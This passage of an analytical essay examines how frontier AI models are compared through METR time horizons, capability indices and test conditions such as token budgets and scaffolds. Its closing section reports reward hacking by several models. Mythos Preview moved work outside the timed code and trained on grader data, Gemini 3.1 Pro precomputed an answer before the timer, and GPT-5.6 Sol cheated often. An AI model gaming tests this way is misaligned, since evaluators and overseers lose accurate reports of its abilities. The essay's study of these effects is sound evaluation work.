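Under METR's formula, a tenfold increase in the horizon always multiplies the odds of success on a given task by the same factor. If *k* is 1, that factor is ten, so on a task where one model succeeds half the time, a model with ten times its horizon would succeed 91% of the time. This holds whether the horizons are 3 and 30 minutes or 30 minutes and 5 hours.

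Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption behind this, that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They used results from 26 models on 228 tasks and replaced the straight line with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data. One of their two versions also used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that places test-takers and questions on one scale. They used it to estimate how hard each task was for AI based on which models solved it.

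The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is barely harder for AI than one that takes two minutes. A model with a 3-minute horizon therefore needs only a modest improvement to reach 30 minutes, but a much larger one to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

To check whether the bend was real, the researchers divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both of their versions predicted better than the straight line on all 12 scores they calculated. Much of the gain came from six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for some of those the new horizon fell outside METR's 95% interval. The strongest models' curves hardly changed. The finding is a good reason to distrust multipliers that involve GPT-4-era models,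 but has little effect on a comparison between, say, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

"Ten times the horizon" can accurately describe the length of the tasks that two models finish half the time, but it does not mean that one model is ten times as capable. Two tenfold jumps in horizon also need not be equal gains in capability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) argues more generally that benchmark scores can rank models but may not show how much better one is than another. Comparing two models' success rates on tasks of the same length, such as 50% and 80% on one-hour tasks, is more informative.

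Nguyen and Fithian's second version gives each model an ability score based on all of its successes and failures, without converting the score into human time. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons were. METR's horizons, though expressed in hours, may therefore be a good measure of ability even where they are a poor measure of task length. Ability is the more useful measure for deciding whether two models are about equal.

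The researchers studied tasks of up to about 30 hours, and they warn that there could be another flat or steep stretch among longer tasks. METR's 27-hour horizons are close to that limit. If tasks of 30 hours and 150 hours are about equally hard for AI, a slightly better model could have a horizon several times as long.

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it often comes from a few people or from an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, worked out how much this matters:

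- Including the uncertainty in the human times made the horizons' confidence intervals 14% wider.
- Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR averages only successful attempts, and people who would have needed the longest are probably more likely to fail or give up.
- A systematic error as large as the typical variation between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10-hour horizon could really be 4.3 hours or 23 hours.

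Yet the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The formula shows why. The chance of success depends only on the ratio of *t* to *h*. If every task really takes people *c* times as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon is also *c* times as long, and the ratio between two models stays the same:

(*c* × *h*₁) / (*c* × *h*₂) = *h*₁ / *h*₂

If METR gives two models horizons of 5 and 10 hours and all its task times are too short by a factor of 2.3, the correct horizons are 11.5 and 23 hours. The second is still twice the first, and the lead in months is unchanged. METR thinks its times are probably too long instead, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day. That error wouldn't change the ratio or the lead either, as long as it affected short and long tasks by the same factor.

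Errors that grow with the length of the task do not cancel when models are compared. For example, METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would make its times for long tasks too short compared with those for short ones. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data. Suppose the true differences in task length, on a logarithmic scale, were all 10% larger than the measured ones. A measured tenfold gap between two models would really be about 12.6-fold, and the true doubling time would be 9% shorter than the measured one. But a measured gap of 10% would really be only about 11%, because models with similar horizons start to fail on tasks of similar length. Errors in the human times are therefore a bigger problem for comparing distant generations than for judging whether two models are level.

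The choice of tasks is another source of error that two models partly share. METR's published intervals include the uncertainty from drawing an entirely new set of tasks, but when two models attempt the same tasks, an unusually easy set raises both horizons. So, as with Anthropic's composite index, an interval for the gap between the models would probably be narrower than their separate intervals suggest, but it would not help compare two models that solve nearly all the tasks.

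### Tasks that are cleaner than real work

The most common objection to METR's chart is that its tasks are unrealistic. Nathan Witkin makes this case in *Against the METR graph* (Transformer, January 2026), responding to a widespread belief that the chart shows AI will soon be able to replace a large share of knowledge workers.

METR accepts much of the objection. It wants self-contained tasks with clear success criteria, so that they are fair to both people and models and a computer can grade them. It agrees that this makes them much "cleaner" than most paid work, which often involves other people and goals that no program can score. In its original research, models did worse on messier tasks. In a later study, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

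In reply, METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, since an employee who already knows the project might need much less time. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do a day of an experienced employee's work. METR also defends the trend by noting that it found similar exponential growth in other fields, even though the horizons themselves were very different.

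Witkin argued in a reply, also published in Transformer, that the benchmarks from other fields have many of the same flaws. Many of their human completion times are guesses, their tasks are also unrealistic, and AI companies train their models aggressively for all of them. Similar trends across several benchmarks are weaker confirmation if they all have the same problems.

The point about training is the most serious one for comparisons between models. If messy work made every model's horizon ten times shorter, the ratios between horizons would stay the same, just as they do with a timing error. But if developers train each new model more heavily on clean tasks with automatic scores, each generation will improve more on METR's suite than at real work, and the suite will exaggerate the difference between generations. Two models could also score the same on the suite even though one is better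 at messy work, if its developer trained it less on tasks like METR's.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work to estimate how much longer models' METR horizons are than their horizons on that work. At 80% success, he estimated that the METR horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's work and 41 times as long as the one on Google's. For the best models on September 1, he estimated a METR horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which puts the horizon on OpenAI's work at about 12 minutes.

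Naam estimated the horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than using horizons measured by METR, and this adds another source of error. He also responds to the criticism that some real tasks are impossible. Such tasks could matter a great deal at the 80% level. Suppose nobody could do 15% of the tasks in a company's records, perhaps because the instructions were too vague. A model would then have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. For a model like Model B in the example above, that would shorten the 80% horizon from 30 minutes to 7.5. A fourfold reduction is far too small to explain a 33-fold gap, but the effect grows quickly with the share of impossible tasks. If more than 20% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect model would have no 80% horizon.

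## Combining many benchmarks into one capability score

Naam could estimate time horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index because the two measures have mostly risen together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the index and reports that index scores explained about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons.

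An index takes much less work to produce than a time horizon, because it can use benchmark scores that developers and researchers have already collected. It can also compare models scored on different benchmarks. Anthropic's composite index, on which Opus 5 and Mythos 5 nearly tied, works the same way.

### The formula

The method comes from item response theory, which Nguyen and Fithian also applied to METR's tasks. A student who gets 70% on a hard exam may be better than one who gets 80% on an easy exam, so educational testers estimate exam difficulty and student ability together.

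In the index, AI models take the place of students and benchmarks take the place of exam questions. Each model has a capability, *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

This is the same logistic curve that METR fits to its tasks. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ:

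| Model's capability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model's capability score must rise about 35 points for the model to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 points for the same gain on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better for separating models close to its difficulty, but it stops being useful sooner as models improve.

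Every benchmark becomes less precise near the top of its range. If the slope is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in a score of 50% changes the model's estimated capability by 0.4 points. The same error in a score of 95% changes it by 2.1 points. Two models can therefore both score around 95% and still differ in capability by several points.

A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian method to estimate a range of plausible values for each model, and publishes a 90% credible interval. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

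Educational testers normally use a student's answer to each question. Developers rarely publish results in that much detail, so the index uses each model's overall score on a benchmark. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would therefore roughly double its influence, even though the questions would be the same.

### Comparing two models through a third

Imagine that Model P scored 73% on Benchmark X and Model Q scored 62% on Benchmark Y, and that neither took the other's test. Model R took both, and scored 50% on X and 27% on Y. To keep the example simple, assume that R's capability is 150 and that both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. The formula can be rearranged to give

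*C* − *D* = ln(score / (1 − score)) / *a*

The comparison then takes four steps:

1. R scored 50% on X, so the difficulty of X is 150.
2. R's 27% on Y puts it about 10 points below that benchmark's difficulty, so the difficulty of Y is 160.
3. P's 73% on X puts it about 10 points above 150, at 160.
4. Q's 62% on Y puts it about 5 points above 160, at 165.

Q has the lower score but the higher capability, because it took the harder test.

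This result depends entirely on R. If R happens to be bad at the kind of problem in Y, the calculation overestimates Y's difficulty and therefore Q's capability. If R had scored 38% on Y, Y's difficulty would be 155 and Q's capability would be 160, the same as P's. In a real fit, many models link the benchmarks, so the models' peculiarities partly cancel out. But when only a few models link two groups of benchmarks, one unusual model can shift the estimated difficulty of a whole group.

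### Why only differences carry meaning

The formula uses only the difference between *C* and *D*, so adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would not change any predicted score. Neither would doubling them all and halving the slopes. The data therefore can't determine where the scale starts or how big a point is, so Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two scores have no uncertainty by definition, and the interval for any other model describes its position relative to them.

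Ho and colleagues originally used a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. GPT-5's score was 46% higher than Sonnet's on the old scale and is 15% higher on the new one, but neither percentage is meaningful. The relative sizes of the gaps between models are much more stable. OpenAI's o3 was 83% of the way from Sonnet to GPT-5 on the old scale and is 85% of the way on the new one, even though the data and the fitting method have changed.

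Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. At that rate, a one-point gap is equivalent to a little less than a month of progress.

### Anthropic's version

When Anthropic introduced its version of the index with Mythos Preview, the data covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public collection, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Anthropic fits the public and internal results together to put them on one scale. Only a few models and benchmarks link the two sets, so Anthropic warns against comparing its scores with the public ones. Comparisons between two Claude models are probably more reliable, since both models are likely to have been run on many of the same internal benchmarks.

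Internal benchmarks are less likely than public ones to leak into a model's training data, but outsiders can't examine them, and the developer decides which ones to include. Anthropic used the capability benchmarks it regularly tracks and called this selection its greatest uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. A company probably tracks the skills it is trying hardest to improve, so the selection may well overstate how capable its newest models are.

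Ho and colleagues looked for a similar bias in public data. They compared estimates from benchmarks that leading developers had reported with estimates from benchmarks that none of them had reported. Models did slightly better on the reported ones, by the equivalent of less than three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring about public benchmarks, but it can't rule out a bias in Anthropic's internal ones.

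Anthropic also refits the entire index at each release, so the same model can get a different score later. Anthropic says these shifts are well within its error bars, but they could still be larger than the 0.8-point gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. A fair comparison therefore has to use scores from the same fit.

### How wide the intervals should be

Anthropic calculates its 95% intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. A model's interval is wide if its score changes a lot depending on which benchmarks are included.

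These intervals are probably too narrow. Anthropic has not published the following calculation, and it is only approximate. Assume that a model's score behaves like an average of results from *n* benchmarks, which vary with a standard deviation of *s*. The standard error due to the choice of benchmarks is then *s*/√*n*. If each refit uses a fraction *f* of the benchmarks, drawn without replacement, the standard deviation of the refits is about

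(*s*/√*n*) × √((1 − *f*)/*f*)

When *f* is 0.8, the last term equals 0.5, so the spread of the refits is half the standard error. Any two random subsets share about four-fifths of their benchmarks, so the refits differ less than they would if each used an entirely new set of benchmarks. Refitting on random halves would have given a spread about equal to the standard error.

If this is right, Opus 5's interval should be about 154 to 172, instead of 158.0 to 167.3. The margin of error on its gap with Mythos 5 would double from about 6 points to about 12, or almost 11 months of progress at Anthropic's old rate. The two models would then fail the equivalence test even with an equivalence margin of 7 points. If the models share many benchmarks, the margin of error on the gap will be somewhat smaller than 12 points.

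Some errors would not show up even in doubled intervals. If Anthropic tested one model at a poor effort setting on every benchmark, all 100 refits would contain the same mistake. The refits also can't reveal a weakness that none of the benchmarks test. If a third of the benchmarks are near copies of one another, almost every random subset will include many of them, so the result will look more stable than it is. Anthropic removed whole families of benchmarks when it checked its estimate of how fast its models were improving, and doing the same for individual scores would be a useful addition to the intervals.

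### Forty benchmarks against 67

Opus 5's capability score is based on 40 benchmarks and has an interval about 15% wider than Mythos 5's, which is based on 67. If every benchmark were equally informative, the interval would be about 29% wider, since √(67/40) is 1.29. The missing benchmarks therefore reduce precision less than expected from their number alone.

Bias is a bigger concern because Opus 5 has no result on at least 27 of Mythos 5's benchmarks. Item response theory corrects for some benchmarks being harder than others, but not for some benchmarks suiting one model better. Suppose Opus 5 would have performed like a model with a score of 158 on 27 missing benchmarks. If all 67 benchmarks counted equally, its overall score would fall from 162.1 to about 160.4, putting it behind Mythos 5 instead of ahead. That could happen if many of the missing benchmarks were about exploiting software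 vulnerabilities, where Opus 5 is much weaker. Anthropic could avoid this problem by publishing a second comparison using only benchmarks with results for both models.

Benchmarks hard enough for the newest models are also scarce. In April, Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were below the level of Mythos Preview, which made that model's score more uncertain. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 are stronger still, so each would need new, harder tests to have as many results in the informative middle of the range.

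### A near tie in public data

Epoch AI's public index provides a check on Anthropic's comparison, with Fable 5 standing in for Mythos 5. As of early September, Opus 5 scored 161.6 (90% interval 158.9 to 164.7) and Fable 5 scored 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8). The two models are again very close, but in the opposite order from Anthropic's index.

If the errors are independent, these intervals imply about a 63% chance that Fable 5 is more capable than Opus 5. The same calculation gives about a 96% chance that Opus 5 is more capable than Opus 4.8, which scored 157.7. The public index therefore provides good evidence that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8, but it provides almost no evidence about whether Opus 5 is better than Fable 5.

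The scores of nearly tied models also change over time. Soon after the launch of Opus 5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported scores of 159 for Opus 5 and 161 for Fable 5, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of both. By early September, Opus 5 had gained more than two points, and GPT-5.6 Sol, at 161.1, was behind both Claude models. New benchmark results and refitting probably explain most of these changes.

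Fable 5 is also a slightly imperfect substitute for Mythos 5, because Opus 4.8 takes over when one of Fable 5's safeguards intervenes. In a table from R&D World (2026), this makes no real difference on most benchmarks, but on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, Fable 5 scores 84.3% and Mythos 5 scores 88.0%. The public index may therefore slightly underestimate the underlying model.

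### One ability or several

The index assumes that a single number describes a model's ability. Epoch AI found good evidence that this is a reasonable approximation, since a model that is good at one category of task, such as math, is usually good at others, such as coding. The median correlation between model rankings on two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

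These correlations are less helpful for comparing models of about the same age. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost everything, so benchmarks that cover both will largely agree. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 came out weeks apart, and benchmarks could easily disagree about which of two such similar models is better.

Ho and colleagues found some consistent exceptions to the single-number assumption. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires interpreting images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

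Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a more systematic search using principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of the scores that account for as much of the variation between models as possible. The first sum gave similar positive weights to all the main benchmarks and accounted for about half the variation. The second gave positive weights to agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to video understanding and very hard math. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

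This second dimension was only borderline significant, but it bears on why benchmark scores rise together. A single underlying ability may make a model better at everything. If so, a tie on the index is good evidence of a tie at AI research, even on tasks that nobody has tested. Alternatively, developers may be working on many separate skills at once, in which case two models can have the same index score and differ widely on a skill that the index leaves out. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for separate skills, and sees stronger evidence in how much developers spend on specialized training data. A tie between two Claude models is probably more informative than a tie between a Claude model and a Gemini model, because the same company trained both Claude models, probably with similar priorities.

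In September 2026, researchers outside Epoch extended the index to four abilities, each named after the benchmarks that depended on it most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests). This version predicted scores left out of the fit far better than a single number did. But the researchers also included human test-takers, who tend to be good at the puzzles and bad at specialist science questions, while many models show the reverse. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from distinguishing people from models, not from capturing differences among models.

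The data were also very thin, with an average of about six scores per test-taker from which to estimate four abilities. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. The runs agreed only after the researchers imposed a ranking on the human groups and assumed that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last. The second assumption is sensible for forecasting but a problem for comparing generations. A new Opus model with few results will score higher than its predecessor largely because the researchers assumed it would.

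### Equal scores, different research ability

Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5 both score 155.9 on Epoch AI's public index, but Opus 4.7 beat Sonnet 5 on almost all of Anthropic's automated research tasks. A higher score doesn't guarantee better results on these tasks either. Opus 4.6 scores 5 points higher than Opus 4.5, equivalent to about four months of progress, but did worse on half of the published results.

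A simple example shows how this can happen. Imagine an index in which half the benchmarks test knowledge and the other half test agentic work, along with an AI research test that depends only on agentic work and has a difficulty of 162 and a slope of 0.1:

| | Knowledge | Agentic work | Overall index | AI research test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 166 | 158 | 162 | 40% |
| Model B | 158 | 166 | 162 | 60% |

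The models tie on the index, but Model B is 8 points ahead on the ability that matters for the research test, a lead equal to about seven months of progress at Epoch's rate. If the test depended equally on knowledge and agentic work, both models would score 50%. A tie on an index therefore means a tie on AI research only if research requires skills in about the same proportions as the index's benchmarks, or if the two models have similar strengths and weaknesses.

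Epoch AI publishes separate versions of its index for math, software engineering and cybersecurity. Soon after its launch, Opus 5 tied with Fable 5 at 161 on the software engineering version, despite being two points behind overall. An AI research version would be more relevant to Anthropic's claim than either the overall or the software engineering score. It would be feasible, because Epoch's minimum for a specialized score is two benchmarks in the field on which the model scores between 5% and 95%, but a score based on so few benchmarks would be very imprecise.

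### Whether every point is the same size

Epoch AI describes the scale of its index as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. A critique from August 2026 argues that no current measure of AI capability has equal units in this sense.

The critique mainly objects that the index's units depend on the choice of curve. With a slope of 0.1, the logistic curve counts improvements from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88%, and from 88% to 95% as about 10 points each, though nothing about the benchmark itself makes them equal. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, on which the first improvement is more than three times as large as the last. The straight line fit the data about as well, explaining 86.8% of the variation compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve, so we can't tell from the data which units are right.

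The method also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape and differs only in its position and steepness. If each benchmark could have its own shape, the scores would only rank the models.

New benchmarks also complicate the score, because people design them to separate the models that exist at the time. If researchers add many difficult coding benchmarks, a model that is especially good at coding will rise on the index. The rise would look like a gain in general capability, but part of it would come from the change in what the index measures.

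Even perfect units of benchmark performance might not be units of capability. Typing speed has well-defined units, but doubling it does not make someone twice as good a writer. METR's time horizon has the same problem. When Epoch launched its index, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the horizon. If that held, a model's horizon might go from 1 hour to 4 and then to 16 as it gained 10 points and then another 10. The two gains are equal on the index, but the second is four times as large in hours.

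Epoch is right in the narrow sense that, on any given benchmark, each additional point multiplies the odds (the expected score divided by the remainder) by the same factor, wherever the model is on the scale. But this follows from the choice of formula. Epoch accepts that other things people care about may not rise in a straight line with the index. Even by the critique's account, a different curve would leave the broad picture much the same. The disagreement matters most for claims about whether progress is speeding up, such as those based on slope ratios, because they compare distances on different parts of the scale.

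### Equal level without equal units

A claim that two models are at exactly the same level depends less on the scale, because stretching or squeezing the scale leaves equal models equal. But nobody can show that two models are exactly equal. "Roughly equal" is a claim about distance, and a gap of 0.8 points can be called small only in comparison with something else.

One way to avoid this problem is to use other models as markers. On the public index, the bottom of Opus 5's interval is almost exactly the score of GPT-5.6 Terra, the cheaper counterpart to Sol, and the top is about two points above Fable 5. The claim that Opus 5 is "probably at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Terra" remains true however someone stretches the scale. It is also easier to understand than a number of points, because people can try the other model themselves. Anthropic could define "comparable" this way, for example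 as better than Opus 4.8 and no better than the next Mythos model.

The choice of curve also affects how much each benchmark counts, so even the order of two nearly tied models is unreliable. For example, on two equally difficult benchmarks with a slope of 0.1, one model might score 50% and 95% while another scores 60% and 90%. If percentages are the right units, the second model is ahead, with an average of 75% against 72.5%. Converting each score to points with the logistic formula before averaging puts the first model ahead by about 1.7 points.

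That is about twice the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on Anthropic's index, so another equally defensible curve could have put Mythos 5 first.

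## How test conditions change the comparison

Indices and time horizons are both calculated from test results, which depend partly on how the test was run. The tester decides how many tokens a model may use, which scaffold it uses, how many attempts it gets, and what happens if it cheats. Several research groups have measured how much these choices affect results by testing the same model under different conditions.

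### Scores rise with the inference budget

The most thorough experiment is reported in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers tested three generations of models from Anthropic (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks, using the same scaffold for all six models. They also reused the institute's results from two cybersecurity tests, which covered a different but overlapping set of models.

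Each model could use far more tokens than usual and submit up to 999 answers per task. In half the runs, the model was told after each answer whether that answer was correct. The researchers counted a task as solved if any answer was correct, then compared scores at the usual and larger token budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
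| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (very hard math) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied a lot between models. On the larger cybersecurity test, a set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

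Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because testers already use large token budgets for them. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, but a budget hundreds of times larger made almost no difference. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help most when a model can use them to search, check its work and revise. Most AI research tasks allow this, so scores on them probably depend on the budget too.

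### Newer models gain more from one long run

Six models form 15 pairs of an older and a newer model. The rank correlations that McFadyen and colleagues report imply that, on both TerminalBench and FrontierMath, the newer model scored higher at the largest budget in 14 of the 15 pairs and gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens in 12. On Humanity's Last Exam, the newer model gained more in only 8 pairs, about what chance would produce.

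Newer models also tended to start solving tasks at smaller budgets. So on most of the benchmarks, a larger budget widens the gap between generations but rarely reverses their order.

A test with a small token budget can make two generations look closer than they are. Suppose an old model scores 40% with 1 million tokens and gains 5 points with each tenfold increase, while a new model scores 42% and gains 12 points. They look comparable at 1 million tokens, but at 10 million the new model leads 54% to 45%. If the tester gives 10 million tokens to the old model and only 1 million to the new one, the old model leads 45% to 42%.

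The order can also depend on the budget when two models are close, as it did for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym.

Testers will also tend to find a bigger gap between generations if they give each model one long attempt rather than many short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones using the same total number of tokens, and counted the ten as a success if any of them worked. Splitting the budget raised the average score on all five benchmarks, but newer models tended to benefit less. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

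### Equal scores at unequal cost

Two models with the same score are not equally useful if one needs far more tokens. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a page of third-party notes that draws on Anthropic's system cards, gives an example from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. Mythos Preview scored about the same as Opus 4.6, so a chart of scores alone would show no progress, but Mythos Preview used 226,000 tokens per task while Opus 4.6 used 1.11 million.

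Whether fewer tokens save money depends on the price per token. If each token from the newer model cost five times as much, the two models would cost about the same per task.

Users can spend any real saving on more attempts. A model that solves half its tasks at a fifth of the cost can try each task five times for the same money. If the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 97% of the time. The real figure would be much lower, because models tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly, as Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data.

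Readers often can't tell what token budget was used to get a score. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources, including system cards and leaderboards, for the benchmarks they studied, and 42 did not state a token limit. Even stated limits can be wrong. Six days after releasing Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected its system card to say that one test had used an unlimited token budget, not a limit of 1 million tokens.

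### Scaffolds

On Anthropic's kernel task, changing the scaffold increased the speedup slightly more than switching from Opus 4.6 to the newer Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speedup with the standard scaffold. Anthropic did not publish a result for Mythos Preview with the experimental scaffold, so it is unclear whether it would still outperform Opus 4.6 if both used that scaffold.

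METR found much smaller effects on time horizons. It normally uses two general-purpose scaffolds. In ReAct, the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, several copies of the model propose and rate possible actions before the model takes one. Critics suspected that these scaffolds understate what models can do with their developers' own coding tools, so METR (2026) tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex.

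Neither Claude Code nor Codex was significantly better than the tool METR compared it with. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of METR's resamples, while Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon. Claude Code and Codex likely did no better partly because they are designed mostly for interactive use. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present.

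METR's preliminary results also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. If so, testing both models with either scaffold would put one at a disadvantage.

Small effects can still change which model ranks higher when scores are close. When Li and colleagues switched GPT-5.5 from Claude Code to Codex, its average rose from 0.663 to 0.682. GLM-5.2 had averaged 0.681 in Claude Code, so the switch erased its lead.

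The same researchers had Opus 4.8 improve the scaffold for a weaker model, LongCat-2.0. After four rounds of changes, LongCat's average score rose by 0.12 on the three tasks used for tuning and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same kind, with no clear gain on unrelated tasks. If a developer tunes its scaffold for a new model on the test tasks but reuses old scores for the previous model, it could easily mistake the effect of tuning for an improvement in the model.

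Scaffolds also affect how many tokens a model uses. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three scaffolds. Success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points, but the number of tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

### Machines, faulty tasks and luck

The computing resources available during a test can change a model's score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the least resources, which is larger than many of the gaps between leading models.

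Faulty tasks can move scores even further. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the same benchmark's 89 tasks. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking of 19 agents. Such faults do little harm when every model takes the same version, but they can mislead when someone compares a score from after the fixes with one from before.

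Some differences in scores are due to chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on a coding benchmark and found that a score based on one run per task could vary by 2.2 to 6 points, depending on which run they picked. A 2-point lead based on single runs is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

### A context bug and early snapshots

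A model's context is the amount of text it can take into account at once. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that a bug in its software had been limiting models to 200,000 tokens of context by default, even if they could handle 1 million. On a long research task, a model limited this way might lose track of earlier experiments. The bug wouldn't affect a model that could only handle 200,000 tokens anyway, so it could hide part of a newer model's advantage.

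Rerunning the tests for Opus 4.6 did not change Anthropic's earlier safety conclusions, but an outsider would have had little chance of noticing the problem from the original scores.

Testers also sometimes evaluate an early snapshot of a model, because waiting for the final version would delay the release. A comparison based on that snapshot can miss later improvements. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its release, and a model can improve a good deal in that time. The UK AI Security Institute tested two snapshots of Mythos Preview, and the later one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks.

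Opus 5's AI research results also come from an early snapshot. Those results were so close to Mythos 5's that a small improvement late in training could have put the released version ahead.

### When a model cheats

Mythos Preview found two new forms of reward hacking in Anthropic's research tasks. In the language-model training task, it moved work outside the part of the program the test timed, so the program looked faster than it was. In the forecasting task, it found the data the grader would use and trained on it. Anthropic excluded every run its checks flagged, and people reviewed the top-scoring runs by hand.

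Undetected cheating can easily distort a comparison. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro calculated an answer before the timer started and returned it during the timed run. This raised its best score on the task by 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the code it was supposed to speed up ran no faster. Averaged over the study's 36 tasks, one such cheat would add 0.017 to a model's overall score, about equal to the gap between the best runs of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

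Testers who detect cheating still have to decide how to count it. Suppose two models each attempt ten tasks. Model A solves five honestly, cheats on three and fails two. Model B solves six honestly and fails four.

| How the tester counts cheating | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 50% | 60% |
| Leave the runs out | 71% | 60% |
| As success | 80% | 60% |

A model might cheat mainly when it is stuck. Leaving out the runs where it cheated would then remove the tasks it finds hardest and raise its score.

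GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold, so its estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored the cheating. When METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this is about the same as Opus 4.6. Counting cheating as success raised the horizon to more than 270 hours. Excluding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, but this left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

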